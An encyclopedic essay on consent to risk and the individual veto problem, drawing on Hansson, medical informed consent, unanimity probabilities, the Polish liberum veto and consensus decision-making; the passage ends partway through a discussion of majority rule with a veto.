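# Consent to risk and the individual veto problem

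## What does it mean to require consent for risk?

Consent to risk is a subject in moral philosophy, law and economics that concerns when one person may expose another to danger, and whether that requires the other person's agreement. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, but drivers do not ask the pedestrians along their route for permission, although every trip puts those pedestrians in a little danger. The individual veto problem arises when the surgeon's rule is applied to drivers, because any one person could then stop the traffic by refusing to agree. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson is among those who have pressed this problem hardest. Understanding it requires knowing what a risk is, what real agreement involves, and why anyone would want to make imposing a risk depend on agreement.

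### Risk and risk imposition

"Risk" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) distinguishes them using the example of smoking. Lung cancer is a risk of smoking, in the sense of a bad event that may or may not happen. Smoking is itself a health risk, in the sense of a cause of such events. A smoker's risk of having their life shortened by smoking, which may be as high as 50%, is a probability. Professional risk analysts usually use "risk" to mean the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity. If they measure severity in deaths, the risk is the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report on American nuclear power.

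Multiplying a risk's probability by its severity is convenient, but it loses information. A 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies comes to 0.001 expected deaths. A 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die comes to 0.0005, so by this measure the second risk is half as bad. Someone who especially wants to avoid disasters might reasonably disagree, so it is safer to keep probability and severity as separate numbers.

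Neither the severity of a harm nor its probability is easy to measure. In *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations*, Placani and Broadhead ask how many headaches equal a severed spine, and whether death at 80 is as great a harm as death at 19. Counting only deaths avoids both questions, because it ignores nonfatal injuries and treats all deaths alike. Placani and Broadhead also distinguish two traditions of interpreting probability, one that treats it as a frequency in some large class of similar cases and another that treats it as a person's degree of belief. A frequency is hard to establish for an event that has never happened.

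A risk imposition is an act that gives another person a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Rowe gives an example in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* Beth drives home drunk, swerving now and then, and narrowly misses Adam, who is on the sidewalk and never notices. On several plausible accounts, Beth has wronged Adam even though he is unhurt, and some philosophers also count the risk itself as a harm to him. If Beth needed Adam's permission, she needed it before she started the car, when neither of them could know how the drive would end, so he would have had to consent to a chance of harm, as with any risk.

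Beth also endangered herself that night, which bothers people much less, or at least differently. Hansson remarks that it makes a moral difference whether someone out to earn a fortune risks their own life or another person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk separates risks that people take voluntarily, risks that others impose on them and they accept, and risks that others impose on them and they do not accept. The probabilities and the number of deaths could be the same in all three cases, so a calculation that contains only those leaves out who chose the risk.

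### What counts as agreement

Medicine has the most developed rules about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the basic structure of consent as one person agreeing to let another do a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to an examination has not thereby agreed to surgery. Medicine normally requires actual consent, which is agreement a person really gives rather than agreement they would give under idealised conditions.

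A patient's agreement counts as consent only if the patient knows what they are agreeing to. A doctor must have disclosed the main risks, benefits and alternatives, and ideally the patient has understood them. The patient does not need to know everything about the subject, so a volunteer in a drug trial can consent without knowing the history of the disease. The older legal standard required doctors to disclose only what doctors customarily disclose. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from it, reasoning that patients should decide which information matters to them.

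The agreement also has to be voluntary, so a threat to make the patient worse off invalidates it. Philosophers disagree about less obvious cases, such as a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Nobody has threatened this patient, but some say the consent is involuntary because the patient has no decent alternative. But a rich patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks doctors wrong that patient by supplying it.

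The patient must also be competent, that is, capable of making the decision. If the patient is not, an earlier written directive applies or a proxy decides.

Finally, the patient must be able to refuse. In medicine, this right holds even when doctors recommend the treatment, when other people would benefit from it, or when the patient has agreed to it several times before. The standard example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors may not force the transfusion on a competent adult, even to save the patient's life.

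Requiring consent protects patients, who usually know their own interests best, but this can't fully explain why doctors may not give the Witness a transfusion, which would protect the patient better. The more popular explanation is autonomy, the idea that people should govern their own lives. But suppose a patient refuses a safe and useful operation because of a simple misunderstanding, and there is no time to clear it up. Autonomy has trouble explaining why doctors still may not operate by force, since the patient has not made an informed choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent examines seven justifications, including trust, ownership of one's body and freedom from other people's arbitrary control, and finds difficulties with every one. It also finds that even the sceptics keep a core of the requirement. When an intervention is risky and invasive and a patient of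 sound mind refuses it, going ahead could be justified only to avoid the most dire consequences.

The patient who misunderstands illustrates an asymmetry between consent and refusal. Consent permits an action only if the person giving it is informed, free and competent, but a refusal can often block the action without meeting those conditions. A consent requirement therefore demands much more of someone who wants to go ahead than of someone who wants to stop.

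In a hospital, requiring consent causes less trouble than one might think, because a refusal covers only the patient's own treatment. The entry describes the patient as having "veto power", even against the will of many expert physicians, but a Jehovah's Witness can veto only their own transfusion, not the next patient's. Someone who declines to join a drug trial stays out of it, and the researchers ask the next candidate. The requirement also has an exception for refusals that would severely endanger third parties. Health measures that affect a whole population at once generally do not require individual consent. Hardly anyone thinks a change in traffic regulations needs every citizen's agreement, although it may greatly change accident rates.

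### Two ways to weigh a risk

Medicine and engineering also differ in how they weigh risks against benefits. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, drawing on Hansson's work, states the difference as two principles. Under the collectivist principle, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if and only if the benefits to that person or anyone else outweigh it. Under the individualist principle, only benefits to the person who bears the risk count.

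Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) finds the collectivist principle in conventional risk analysis, where analysts add up everyone's benefits and everyone's risks and compare the totals. The individualist principle comes from clinical medicine. An ethics committee applying it to a trial asks whether each participant's own benefits outweigh that participant's own risks. According to Hansson, the two practices seem to have grown out of habits of thought and social relations in each field, rather than out of an argument that reactors and drug trials deserve different treatment.

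The individualist principle differs from a consent requirement, since each can allow a risk that the other forbids. If benefit is measured medically, the individualist principle would allow giving the Jehovah's Witness a transfusion, because it benefits them more than it endangers them. A consent requirement would forbid it because they refuse. A healthy volunteer, on the other hand, may agree to a risky experiment purely to help future patients. A consent requirement would allow this, but the individualist principle would not, unless "benefit" is stretched to include the satisfaction of having helped. Under both, a large gain to other people is never enough on its own to justify a risk. The two will also often give the same verdict if people are usually the best judges of their own good, because a person's agreement is then decent evidence that the risk is worth it for them.

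### The repairman and the gas leak

Hansson uses a case to show what bothers people about the collectivist principle. A chemical factory has a serious gas leak in its machine room, and only one person at hand is competent to repair it. If the managers send him in immediately, he has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job. If they instead release the gas into the environment, he runs no particular risk, but each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 probability of dying from the fumes.

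Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas leads to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. Anyone who wants to minimise expected deaths must therefore send him in, and this choice is unlikely to look like a mistake afterwards. If the neighbours' chances of dying are independent, the probability that the gas kills at most one of them is about 1 in 2,000. Hansson grants that sending the repairman is a fairly safe way to keep the number of actual deaths down, and claims only that it is not the sole rational choice. A decision-maker might refuse because sending him would be unfair to a single individual and would infringe that person's rights.

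It is hard to argue against expected utility with this case, because releasing the gas kills about nine more people on average, and many people will think that the repairman should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk has a version in which the expected deaths are nearly equal. The choice is between a 0.9 chance of death for one person and a 0.01 chance for each of 100 people, so the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1. If the chances are independent, spreading the risk also gives a 37% probability that nobody dies, against 10% if one person bears it. Expected utility still requires the managers to pick the one person, which looks much harder to defend in this version.

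Both versions raise the same worry about adding up harms across people. Trading a harm for a benefit makes sense within a single life, because the patient who endures the pain of an operation is also the one who gets well. The repairman gets no such benefit. He stands to lose nine chances in ten of staying alive, while no neighbour stands to lose more than one in a thousand. The figure of 10 expected deaths is accurate, but no one person faces that loss. The collectivist sum doesn't depend on who bears each risk, so enough small risks to other people can always outweigh a near-certain death.

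Suppose the repairman hears the odds and volunteers. The probabilities have not changed, but most of the objection to sending him goes away. If he refuses and the managers push him in and lock the door, the sum is still the same, but this looks close to murder. Requiring consent appeals to people who dislike the collectivist principle because it accounts for this difference by leaving the decision about a sacrifice to the person who would make it. But it does not solve the managers' problem. The neighbours have not agreed to breathe the gas, so if the repairman says no, every remaining option endangers somebody who has not consented.

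### A plant and its neighbours

Unlike gas leaks, most impositions of risk are not emergencies. Hansson describes a polluting industry in Sweden whose economic advantages to the whole population outweigh the total health risk. The people who live nearby bear all of that risk but receive a much smaller share of the advantages.

Suppose a plant gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of death every year. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 a year, or about one a century. Each neighbour's yearly risk is a thousandth of the risk the escaping gas would have posed. Over fifty years beside the plant, a neighbour's risk adds up to about 1 in 20,000.

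The plant is easy to justify under the collectivist principle. If an analyst values a death at $10 million, the risk costs $100,000 a year, or $10 per neighbour, and a plant of any size probably brings in far more than that. Under the individualist principle, the result depends on the neighbour. Someone who works at the plant may well gain on balance. A retired neighbour who buys nothing the plant makes, and whose town gets nothing from it, bears a small risk for no return, so that person's exposure is unacceptable however much the rest of the country gains.

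If consent is required, the plant's owners need more than a calculation. They would have to explain the risk to the neighbours, and informed consent is harder to obtain here than in a hospital. The neighbours could not check the figure by watching who falls ill. By Hansson's rule of thumb, studies of disease in populations reliably detect an extra risk only when it is at least about a tenth of the background rate. For a common fatal disease, that means a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, and the plant's contribution is more than a hundred times smaller. The neighbours would have to trust the experts, and Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. Consent would also have to be voluntary, and it may not be for anyone who cannot afford to move. If these conditions were met, the owners could start the plant once all 10,000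 neighbours had agreed.

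## How does a consent requirement give everyone a veto?

Suppose 9,999 of the plant's 10,000 neighbours agree to the extra risk and one says no. When one patient refuses a treatment, a hospital can still treat the others. The plant's owners can't exempt one neighbour, because the same smoke reaches every house. They can keep the plant shut, against the wishes of 9,999 people, or run it and endanger someone who has refused. If they need everyone's consent, they must keep it shut.

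The general argument goes like this:

1. Nobody may impose a risk on a person without that person's actual consent.
2. Anyone who can consent can also refuse, and a refusal makes the imposition wrong.
3. Nearly every collective activity imposes risks on many people at once, with no way to spare only those who refuse.
4. Among that many people, somebody will refuse.
5. So nearly every collective activity is wrong.

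Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, which would rule out roads and power stations. Philosophers instead use the argument to show that at least one premise must be false.

Even without the prediction that somebody will refuse, the other premises have the uncomfortable consequence of giving each affected person an individual veto, the power to stop an activity by refusing consent. In a town where everyone likes the buses, any resident could still stop them by changing their mind.

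### Cars and coal

Hansson raises the veto problem when asking whether contract theories can handle risk. These theories base moral rules on an agreement among the people those rules bind, so the obvious extension is to permit a risk if everyone involved agrees to it. Hansson tests this on two everyday activities. Suppose Anna drives a car and Bo heats his house with coal. Bo can veto Anna's driving because she might run him over, and Anna can veto Bo's coal fire because its emissions add to health risks that affect her. If everyone uses this power, the result is what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

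Anna and Bo might well prefer a town with both cars and coal fires to a town with neither, and if they were the only two people in it, they could make a deal. But Hansson is writing about a complex society, where everyone does things that slightly affect many other people, and these effects add up. Thousands of coal fires do a lot to the air even though each does little, and each householder would need permission from everyone who breathes it. Hansson's own solution builds on the fact that everyone both imposes and bears risks.

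The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* applies the argument to industry. If everyone had to consent, it would be virtually impossible to find a site for a plant that society needs but whose emissions may disturb the people nearby. A few refusals would be enough to block the plant, and everybody else would be worse off.

Collective activities expose many people to risk, and even private activities do. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of someone making toast, which carries some risk, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. One could reply that risks this small don't count, but then someone has to say how small a risk must be before it stops counting.

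Stopping a risky activity can also be dangerous. If Anna vetoes Bo's coal fire in a Swedish winter and he has no other heating, he may freeze. Hansson notes that actual consent is not much help when every option carries some risk and all the parties claim a right to avoid risks that others want to impose. One could answer that Anna doesn't impose the cold on Bo, and only refuses to let him impose smoke on her. That may be right, but it means that the default, which is what happens without an agreement, needs nobody's consent, so Bo can be left with a cold house he never agreed to.

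### Will somebody really refuse?

A consent requirement would do much less damage if people nearly always said yes, but public health suggests that they don't. *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, an article on when a group can count as having consented, observes that health measures normally apply to a whole group with no way to opt out, and that usually some members agree while others do not. For example, a minority typically resists fluoridation of drinking water. Another example is a law against duelling. The philosopher Richard Arneson pointed out that people who would accept a challenge to save their honour might still welcome such a law, because they would rather not face challenges at all. But he admitted that there will always be some dissenters, and if only one in a thousand of the plant's 10,000 neighbours refuses, ten people will have withheld consent.

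People would probably also refuse consent more often for technology than for medicine. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, finds that people disagree much less about what medicine is for. Most people want to be healthy, and a sick person's need is urgent. Technology serves many purposes, some of which people living nearby don't share. When phone companies put up antennas for 3G, the mobile network that made video on phones practical, some opponents objected that the existing antennas were sufficient for messages. They called the new ones "games-antennas for addicted consumers", a complaint that a lower estimate of the radiation risk would not have answered.

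The opponents disputed the size of the risk too. They cited many scientific papers that found harm from the radiation, while public advisory bodies called that evidence flawed. Asveld thinks such disputes are less likely in medicine, where researchers test new products under controlled conditions and only qualified people may prescribe many of them. Engineers assessing a new technology must make assumptions about how people will use it and what might make it fail, and different engineers make different assumptions.

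Patients have also accepted the basic premises of medicine before anyone asks for their consent, so the consent procedure can focus on preventing abuse. People who reject those premises mostly stay away from doctors. An antenna's neighbours are whoever lives nearby, including people who think the whole network is a mistake.

Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need more extensive debate than medical ones, but that the individual's judgment should be less binding. The argument for making it less binding is that a patient decides only whether a risk is worth taking, after experts have established how large it is. With technology, these two questions are hard to separate, and a trained person may be much better at estimating the risk.

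The possibility of factual error seems too weak to explain why the neighbours should lose their veto, since a patient's refusal can stand even if it rests on a plain misunderstanding. A better explanation is that a patient's refusal stops one treatment, while a neighbour's refusal could deprive a whole district of a phone network. Asveld leaves scale out of the comparison because others have discussed it widely.

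### Consent procedures for groups

Engineers, land-use planners and companies have nonetheless tried to borrow informed consent from medicine. They would tell the affected people about a project and its risks, then ask them to agree. Hansson has argued that these attempts fail, partly because of the veto.

Asking for consent requires knowing whom to ask. A doctor can ask the patient, but an engineering project has no precise list of the people it will affect. A plant's owners could knock on every door within some distance of its chimney, but they would still miss people downwind, commuters and families who will move in next year. Even if every affected person were willing to agree, the owners could not show that they had everyone's agreement.

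Hansson also thinks it unrealistic to give a veto to every individual whom an engineering project affects. On Hansson's view, the veto is part of informed consent, so a procedure that informs and consults people without letting them opt out is not informed consent. A patient who refuses surgery has not consented to it, even if the surgeon listens carefully before operating. Asveld describes a procedure without a veto, participatory technology assessment, which several European countries use. As in informed consent, organisers inform laypeople about a new technology and its risks and then ask for their opinion, but the opinion is only advice.

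Hansson's main objection is that consent makes people judge ready-made proposals. By the time the owners ask the neighbours for consent, they have picked the site and designed the chimney. A neighbour might want a better filter or a plant ten miles away, or might question whether anyone needs the product, but none of these answers the question "Do you consent?" Hansson wants the public to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives.

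This last complaint is that consent gives people the wrong kind of power, whereas the complaint about vetoes is that it gives each person too much. The two are slightly at odds, because the power to refuse could help people shape a proposal. Owners who know that a single neighbour can stop the plant have a strong reason to consult the neighbours before settling on a design. If the neighbours can only offer opinions, the owners can invite them to every planning meeting and still ignore them. Hansson is right, though, that the power to refuse does not guarantee people a role in shaping the proposal.

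Hansson allows that informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individuals, such as customers and employees. This fits the argument about vetoes, because someone can turn down a dangerous job at the plant without stopping the plant from opening.

### How a veto differs from a prohibition

Two other problems about risk are easy to confuse with the veto problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised one of them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how small the risk of a harm can be and still violate someone's rights, if inflicting the harm itself would violate them. Killing a person violates their rights, and so, presumably, does exposing them for no good reason to a 50% chance of death. It is much less clear whether exposing them to a one-in-a-billion chance does. Nozick's question is about how far a right extends, so it would arise even if there were only two people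 in the world.

If any chance of harm violates a person's right, then nearly every ordinary act would be forbidden. This objection is called the paralysis problem, and *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) treats it as an influential criticism of rights-based views. The paper examines two ways to avoid it, which are to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, or to deny that rights are absolute. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) finds the same objection in work that Samuel Scheffler and Christopher Schroeder published in the 1980s. Steigleder adds that the people who impose risks also have rights, including a right to act freely within certain limits, which a ban on all risk would violate.

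Unlike a strict prohibition, which applies whatever people want, a consent requirement gives each person a veto that they can waive. Suppose the twelve inhabitants of an island are thinking of buying a truck. If endangering other people is strictly forbidden, nobody may drive the truck, even if all twelve want it. If driving requires consent, they may drive it once all twelve agree, but any one of them can prevent this by refusing.

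In practice, the paralysis and veto problems overlap because people can usually waive their rights. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, calls this the Consent Idea: if you have a right that others not do something, they may do it once you agree. Asking for permission therefore avoids paralysis on the island, but in a city somebody refuses, or there are too many people to ask. So when people can waive the right against risk, the veto problem is the part of the paralysis problem that remains after everyone has had a chance to waive it.

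The two also differ in what it takes to override them. The person making toast has not asked the neighbours, and none of them has objected. If the plant's owners ask first and go ahead after somebody says no, they act against an express refusal. A person can think the toast is fine without thinking that the owners may ignore the refusal.

### What the argument proves

If the conclusion is absurd, the natural premise to give up is that every imposition of risk requires consent. Someone who gives it up can still hold that some impositions of risk do. Similarly, it is sometimes right to break a promise, for instance to save a life, but that doesn't show that promises don't matter.

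McCarthy takes a position in between, holding that we have a right that others not impose risks on us, but that this right is not absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it without your consent, but not if you need it to save your own life. McCarthy borrows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that someone may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. The heavier the burden, the more good is needed, and some burdens may be so heavy that no amount of good is enough.

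McCarthy measures the burden of a risk much as risk analysts do, by multiplying the harm by its probability. An everyday risk is a very light burden, so ordinary benefits can justify it. Exposing someone to a high dose of radiation in an experiment is such a heavy burden that the benefits normally can't justify it, and only the person's consent can make it permissible.

In the remaining cases, where the benefits are large enough to justify the risk, McCarthy argues that one ought, other things being equal, to *seek* consent but need not obtain it. This duty lapses if asking would be too burdensome. I did not have to ask you about the drug, for example, because you were on holiday and hard to reach. Asking is often just as hard with risks, because it may be unclear who will bear them or there may be too many people to ask. A driver therefore has no duty to consult every pedestrian in the city.

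On McCarthy's account, one sometimes needs consent, sometimes ought to ask for it but may go ahead regardless of the answer, and sometimes needn't ask at all. The plant probably belongs in the second category, assuming it does enough good. Writing to 10,000 households is inconvenient, but a company can manage it. Asking can be useful even if the owners may go ahead despite refusals. They might learn, for example, that a neighbour has weak lungs and so bears a heavier burden than the average figure suggests. They might also find an inexpensive change that would satisfy most of the people who refuse.

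Smith objects to McCarthy's theory that if the pleasure of eating toast can outweigh your neighbour's right not to be endangered, then rights seem to count for very little. Other philosophers call this the "cheapening of rights" problem. McCarthy accepts that some infringements are trivial, and suspects that people who find this strange still partly think of rights as absolute. Smith replies that one can give up absolute rights and still insist that a wish for toast is never a good enough reason to infringe a right. The fact that I may take your drug to save my life doesn't show that I may take it for fun.

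Smith may well be right about this, but the answer to the veto argument doesn't depend on it. Someone could believe that making toast infringes nobody's rights and still believe that radiation experiments require consent. The answer works as long as some risks require consent and others do not, which almost everyone believes before they have any theory about it.

In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) recognized the practical difficulty more than twenty years before Hansson's article and drew a more hopeful conclusion. MacLean discusses centralized decisions, in which one body decides on a risk that many people will bear. He argues that the most promising way to justify such a decision is by the consent of those people, and that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency are unlikely to do much to justify it. Because actual consent is impossible to obtain from large numbers of people, MacLean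 looks for other kinds and asks what a reasonable person would agree to. He arrives at three models of consent, each able to justify more than the last but also more controversial.

Hansson doubts that imagined agreement can replace actual consent. Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are. One may care most about avoiding the worst outcome and another about the average, and decades of debate have produced no single rule for risk that everyone in an ideal discussion would have to accept. A philosopher could guarantee agreement by stipulating that they all follow the same rule, but then the justification would come from the rule rather than from their agreement.

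Hansson still treats consent as relevant to collective risk, listing it among the things that a reasonably accurate account of risk must take seriously, along with who acts and with what intentions. Hansson also starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks what could override it. The objection is only that informed consent, with its individual veto, is the wrong procedure for groups. Even that is open to dispute, and one alternative would give each person a say in proportion to what they have at stake.

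The examples also limit how much the argument can prove. A car in the street and a coal fire next door each add only a little to the risks people already face, and most people gain from living in a society that allows them, so it seems absurd for one person to be able to stop them all. But suppose the plant gave each of its 10,000 neighbours a one-in-ten chance of death every year, killing 1,000 of them on average in the first year. If a few hundred neighbours refused, the owners could hardly reply that everybody in a complex society has to put up with something. The refusal would no longer look like obstruction, even though the neighbours are just as numerous and as hard to identify as before.

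## How often would a rule of unanimity block decisions?

The veto argument depends on a prediction that in a large enough group, somebody will refuse. A simple probability calculation shows how large the group must be. The calculation counts only sincere refusals, from people who do not want the risk. Holdouts, who would accept the risk but say no to get a better price, would make agreement even rarer.

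### The arithmetic

Under a unanimity rule, a proposal passes only if nobody refuses. Suppose each affected person accepts with probability p, and the answers are independent, meaning that knowing one person's answer does not help predict anyone else's. Two people then both accept with probability p × p, and n people all accept with probability pⁿ.

Let p be 0.999, so that each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing. The twelve islanders who want a truck will all agree about 99% of the time. The chance that all 10,000 of the plant's neighbours will agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.5 in 100,000.

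| People affected | Chance that all accept, if each accepts with probability 0.999 | Refusal rate that gives an even chance of unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 1 in 18 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 1 in 14,400 |
| 8 billion | effectively zero | 1 in 11.5 billion |

If each person is unlikely to refuse and the expected number of refusals is k, the chance of unanimity is roughly e⁻ᵏ, where e is about 2.718. The neighbours have ten expected refusals, so their chance of unanimity is e⁻¹⁰, or about 4.5 in 100,000. An even chance requires about 0.7 expected refusals, however large the group is. Unanimous consent to an activity that endangered everyone alive, as some people fear advanced AI would, would therefore be likely only if the expected number of refusals on the whole planet were less than one.

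In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) similarly calculates the chance that a policy harms nobody. If each of 1,000 citizens has an independent 1% chance of being harmed, the chance that all of them escape harm is practically zero. With a smaller individual chance, it takes a larger population to get the same result, but for any chance above zero, the probability that nobody is harmed approaches zero as the population grows.

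### Correlated opinions

Real answers aren't independent, because neighbours talk to each other and read the same news. This can greatly change the chance of unanimous acceptance. In the extreme case where all 10,000 neighbours always give the same answer, it is 0.999.

A less extreme case is a town that is equally likely to have had a health scare or not. Each neighbour refuses with probability 1 in 100,000 without a scare and about 1 in 500 after one, so the average refusal rate is still one in a thousand. Unanimity has a 90% chance without a scare and is practically impossible after one. The overall chance of unanimity is therefore about 45%, which is 10,000 times higher than before.

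Stable differences between people have the opposite effect. If ten particular neighbours are certain to refuse and the other 9,990 are certain to accept, the average refusal rate is again one in a thousand, but unanimity is impossible. Fluoridation looks more like this case. Correlation therefore raises the chance of unanimity most for proposals that hardly anyone minds when things are calm, and cannot raise it at all if even one person is certain to refuse.

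### Whose refusal counts?

Rae argues that inaction, which the discussion so far has treated as neutral, is as much a choice of policy as action, because a community ends up with some outcome on every issue. If people disagree about which outcome they want, at least one of them will get an outcome they did not agree to, so universal consent is impossible. A unanimity rule then gives the advantage to whoever prefers the default. In Rae's example, the rule entitles me to keep my twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed your sick child, unless I choose to part with the coat.

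The effect of a unanimity rule depends on the default. If the plant has not been built, one neighbour can keep it from opening. If it is already running and the town needs unanimity to close it, the owner can keep it open against the wishes of all 10,000 neighbours. A rule can also use a default other than the status quo. In Rae's reading of the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, public spending needs unanimous support to continue as well as to grow, so a single refusal ends an existing programme.

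A defender of consent can reasonably reply that imposing a risk requires consent, but changing a policy does not in itself. The owner of a running plant imposes a risk every day and needs the neighbours' consent every day, while the neighbours impose no comparable risk by asking the owner to stop. On this view, the default is that nobody endangers anybody, regardless of what is happening now. That resolves the case of the plant, but it assumes that some option endangers nobody.

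### Contradictory vetoes

Suppose a chemical firm has left leaking drums of solvent on the north side of a town. Leaving them there endangers the people in the north. Trucking them away endangers the people in the south, because the only road out runs through there. Burning the solvent on the spot endangers everyone. One of these three things will happen, but if each resident may veto any option that endangers them, somebody in the north can veto leaving the drums, somebody in the south can veto moving them, and anyone can veto the fire.

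The vetoes in this town contradict each other, so the authorities cannot respect them all. This happens whenever every available option, including the default, endangers at least one person who refuses the risk.

One could reply, as with Bo's cold house, that the default needs nobody's consent. The south can then veto the trucks, but the north has no veto over the leak, even though the firm put the drums there without asking anyone. One could instead hold the firm responsible and demand that it remove the danger. That seems right, but the firm would still have to send its trucks through the south.

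Looking for an option that nobody refuses may work in a small group, but it helps little in a large one. If the plant's owners offered the 10,000 neighbours a hundred different designs, and each neighbour had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing each design, the chance that at least one design won unanimous consent would be only about 0.45%.

### The liberum veto

The best-known political test of unanimity took place in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, whose parliament, the Sejm, had to pass laws unanimously. In its developed form, the *liberum veto* ("free veto") let a single member end a session and cancel everything passed during it.

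The historian Władysław Czapliński, in *Das Problem der Einstimmigkeit im polnischen Sejm im 17. Jahrhundert*, counts 100 Sejms between 1587 and 1696, of which 26 ended without result. Nine of the 56 Sejms up to 1648 failed, compared with 17 of the 44 afterwards. From 1573 to 1763, about 150 Sejms met and 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto.

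This is a bad record for a parliament, but it is much better than one would expect from the number of envoys. The lower chamber had about 190, and if each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a bill, only about 15% of bills would pass. Yet the Sejm of 1661 passed 143 laws.

Czapliński's explanation is that for a long time a small opposition succeeded only when the majority tacitly agreed with it. Otherwise the majority moved on to the next item or persuaded the opponents to give way. Envoys whose home districts had instructed them to oppose a bill could abstain, and the chamber would record the law as unanimous. Opponents could also face threats. In 1655 an envoy named Dembicki shouted that anyone who cast a veto would not leave the chamber alive, and the others answered "Amen, amen."

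The turning point came in 1652, when the envoy Władysław Siciński objected to extending the Sejm's session past its legal limit and then left. Choińska-Mika, in *Zgoda wszystkich czy arytmetyka?* ("Agreement of all, or arithmetic?"), describes how the speaker suspended the session and sent people to find him, hoping he would withdraw the objection. After nearly two days, the speaker closed the Sejm, which had passed nothing. The law did forbid extensions, but the speaker's decision implied that one person's protest was enough, at least on the question of extensions. In 1669 a veto ended a Sejm before its legal time was up.

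Historians disagree about how much of the damage to blame on the rule. Władysław Konopczyński, who wrote a large book on the veto, gave a bleak account of the Sejm. Choińska-Mika argues that the early Sejm never required literal unanimity. Its members sought general agreement, weighed opinions instead of counting them, and could decide over the protests of individuals or groups. Choińska-Mika traces the later breakdown to factions, patronage and an increasingly rigid legalism. In *It is by unrule that Poland stands*, Dalibor Roháč argues that the veto gets too much blame for the fall of a country with powerful enemies, and that unanimity in some ways suited a society with deep religious divisions. An episode from 1661 fits this last point. Bogusław Radziwiłł forced the Sejm to drop a measure it had already agreed to against the Arians, a Protestant minority, by threatening to break up the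 session.

The nobles kept the rule because they feared that the king could buy a majority with titles, pensions and cheap leases on crown land, and they trusted that a few honest envoys would always hold out against him. Unanimity makes it harder to pass a bad law through corruption, because everybody has to be corrupted, but it also lets someone stop a good law by corrupting just one person, as foreign powers later did by paying envoys.

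The Sejm is an imperfect model for consent to risk. One objection could undo a whole session's work, whereas a neighbour who refuses the plant stops only the plant. The envoys also knew each other and met repeatedly, so they had reasons to compromise that 10,000 strangers lack. Still, the Sejm worked best when its members did not treat every objection as final.

### Vetoes that do not work

Something similar happens in modern bodies that decide by consensus. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody speaks, the decision stands without a vote. Eva Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, argues from earlier case studies that members often can't block a decision by objecting, although researchers have generally assumed that any member can.

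Sometimes objectors can't block a decision because the others can resort to a majority vote. In June 2014 the British Prime Minister David Cameron threatened to veto the European Council's choice of president for the European Commission. But the rules required only a qualified majority, so the leaders voted and approved the choice despite the opposition of Cameron and Hungary's Viktor Orbán. The agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO) also provides for a vote if consensus fails. In practice the WTO never holds one, so each member in effect has a veto.

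Even under a unanimity rule, not everyone can use their veto. Krick cites a study of the WTO which found that a country blocking a decision alone comes under pressure that arguably only large members can withstand for long. Social norms also discourage objections. Members are expected to raise concerns while the group is still debating, and someone who objects at the end without new arguments can expect contempt. Speaking up also becomes harder the more the others seem to agree.

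Krick contrasts this with a strict unanimity vote, in which every member has an equal and effective veto. Consensus bodies avoid deadlock partly by penalising refusal or giving it no effect, so their ability to reach decisions does not prove that unanimity is workable. Krick notes that a decision without open opposition may have everyone's support or only a majority's, or may reflect the dominance of one powerful member. If the plant's owners called a meeting, asked for objections and took silence as agreement, they would probably get their plant, but a neighbour who was afraid to speak would not have consented.

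### Majority rule with a veto

Unanimity has another weakness when people are unsure whether a proposal is good for them. A member with mild doubts cannot express them without blocking the proposal. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, recommend majority rule with veto power instead. Each member votes yes, no or veto. The proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes; otherwise it fails.

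The model has two kinds of members. Some would lose from the reform whatever the facts are. The rest all want it if the facts favour it and oppose it otherwise, but each has only one unreliable piece of evidence. Members cannot discuss the evidence before voting.

Under unanimity, the vote of an uncertain member with bad news about the reform matters only if everyone else says yes. If the others are voting on their evidence, they must all have good news, which outweighs one piece of bad news. So the member has a reason to say yes and keep the bad news private. But if everyone reasons this way, a yes no longer reveals much about anyone's evidence. In equilibrium, members with bad news sometimes say yes and sometimes block, and the group passes some bad reforms and blocks some good ones.

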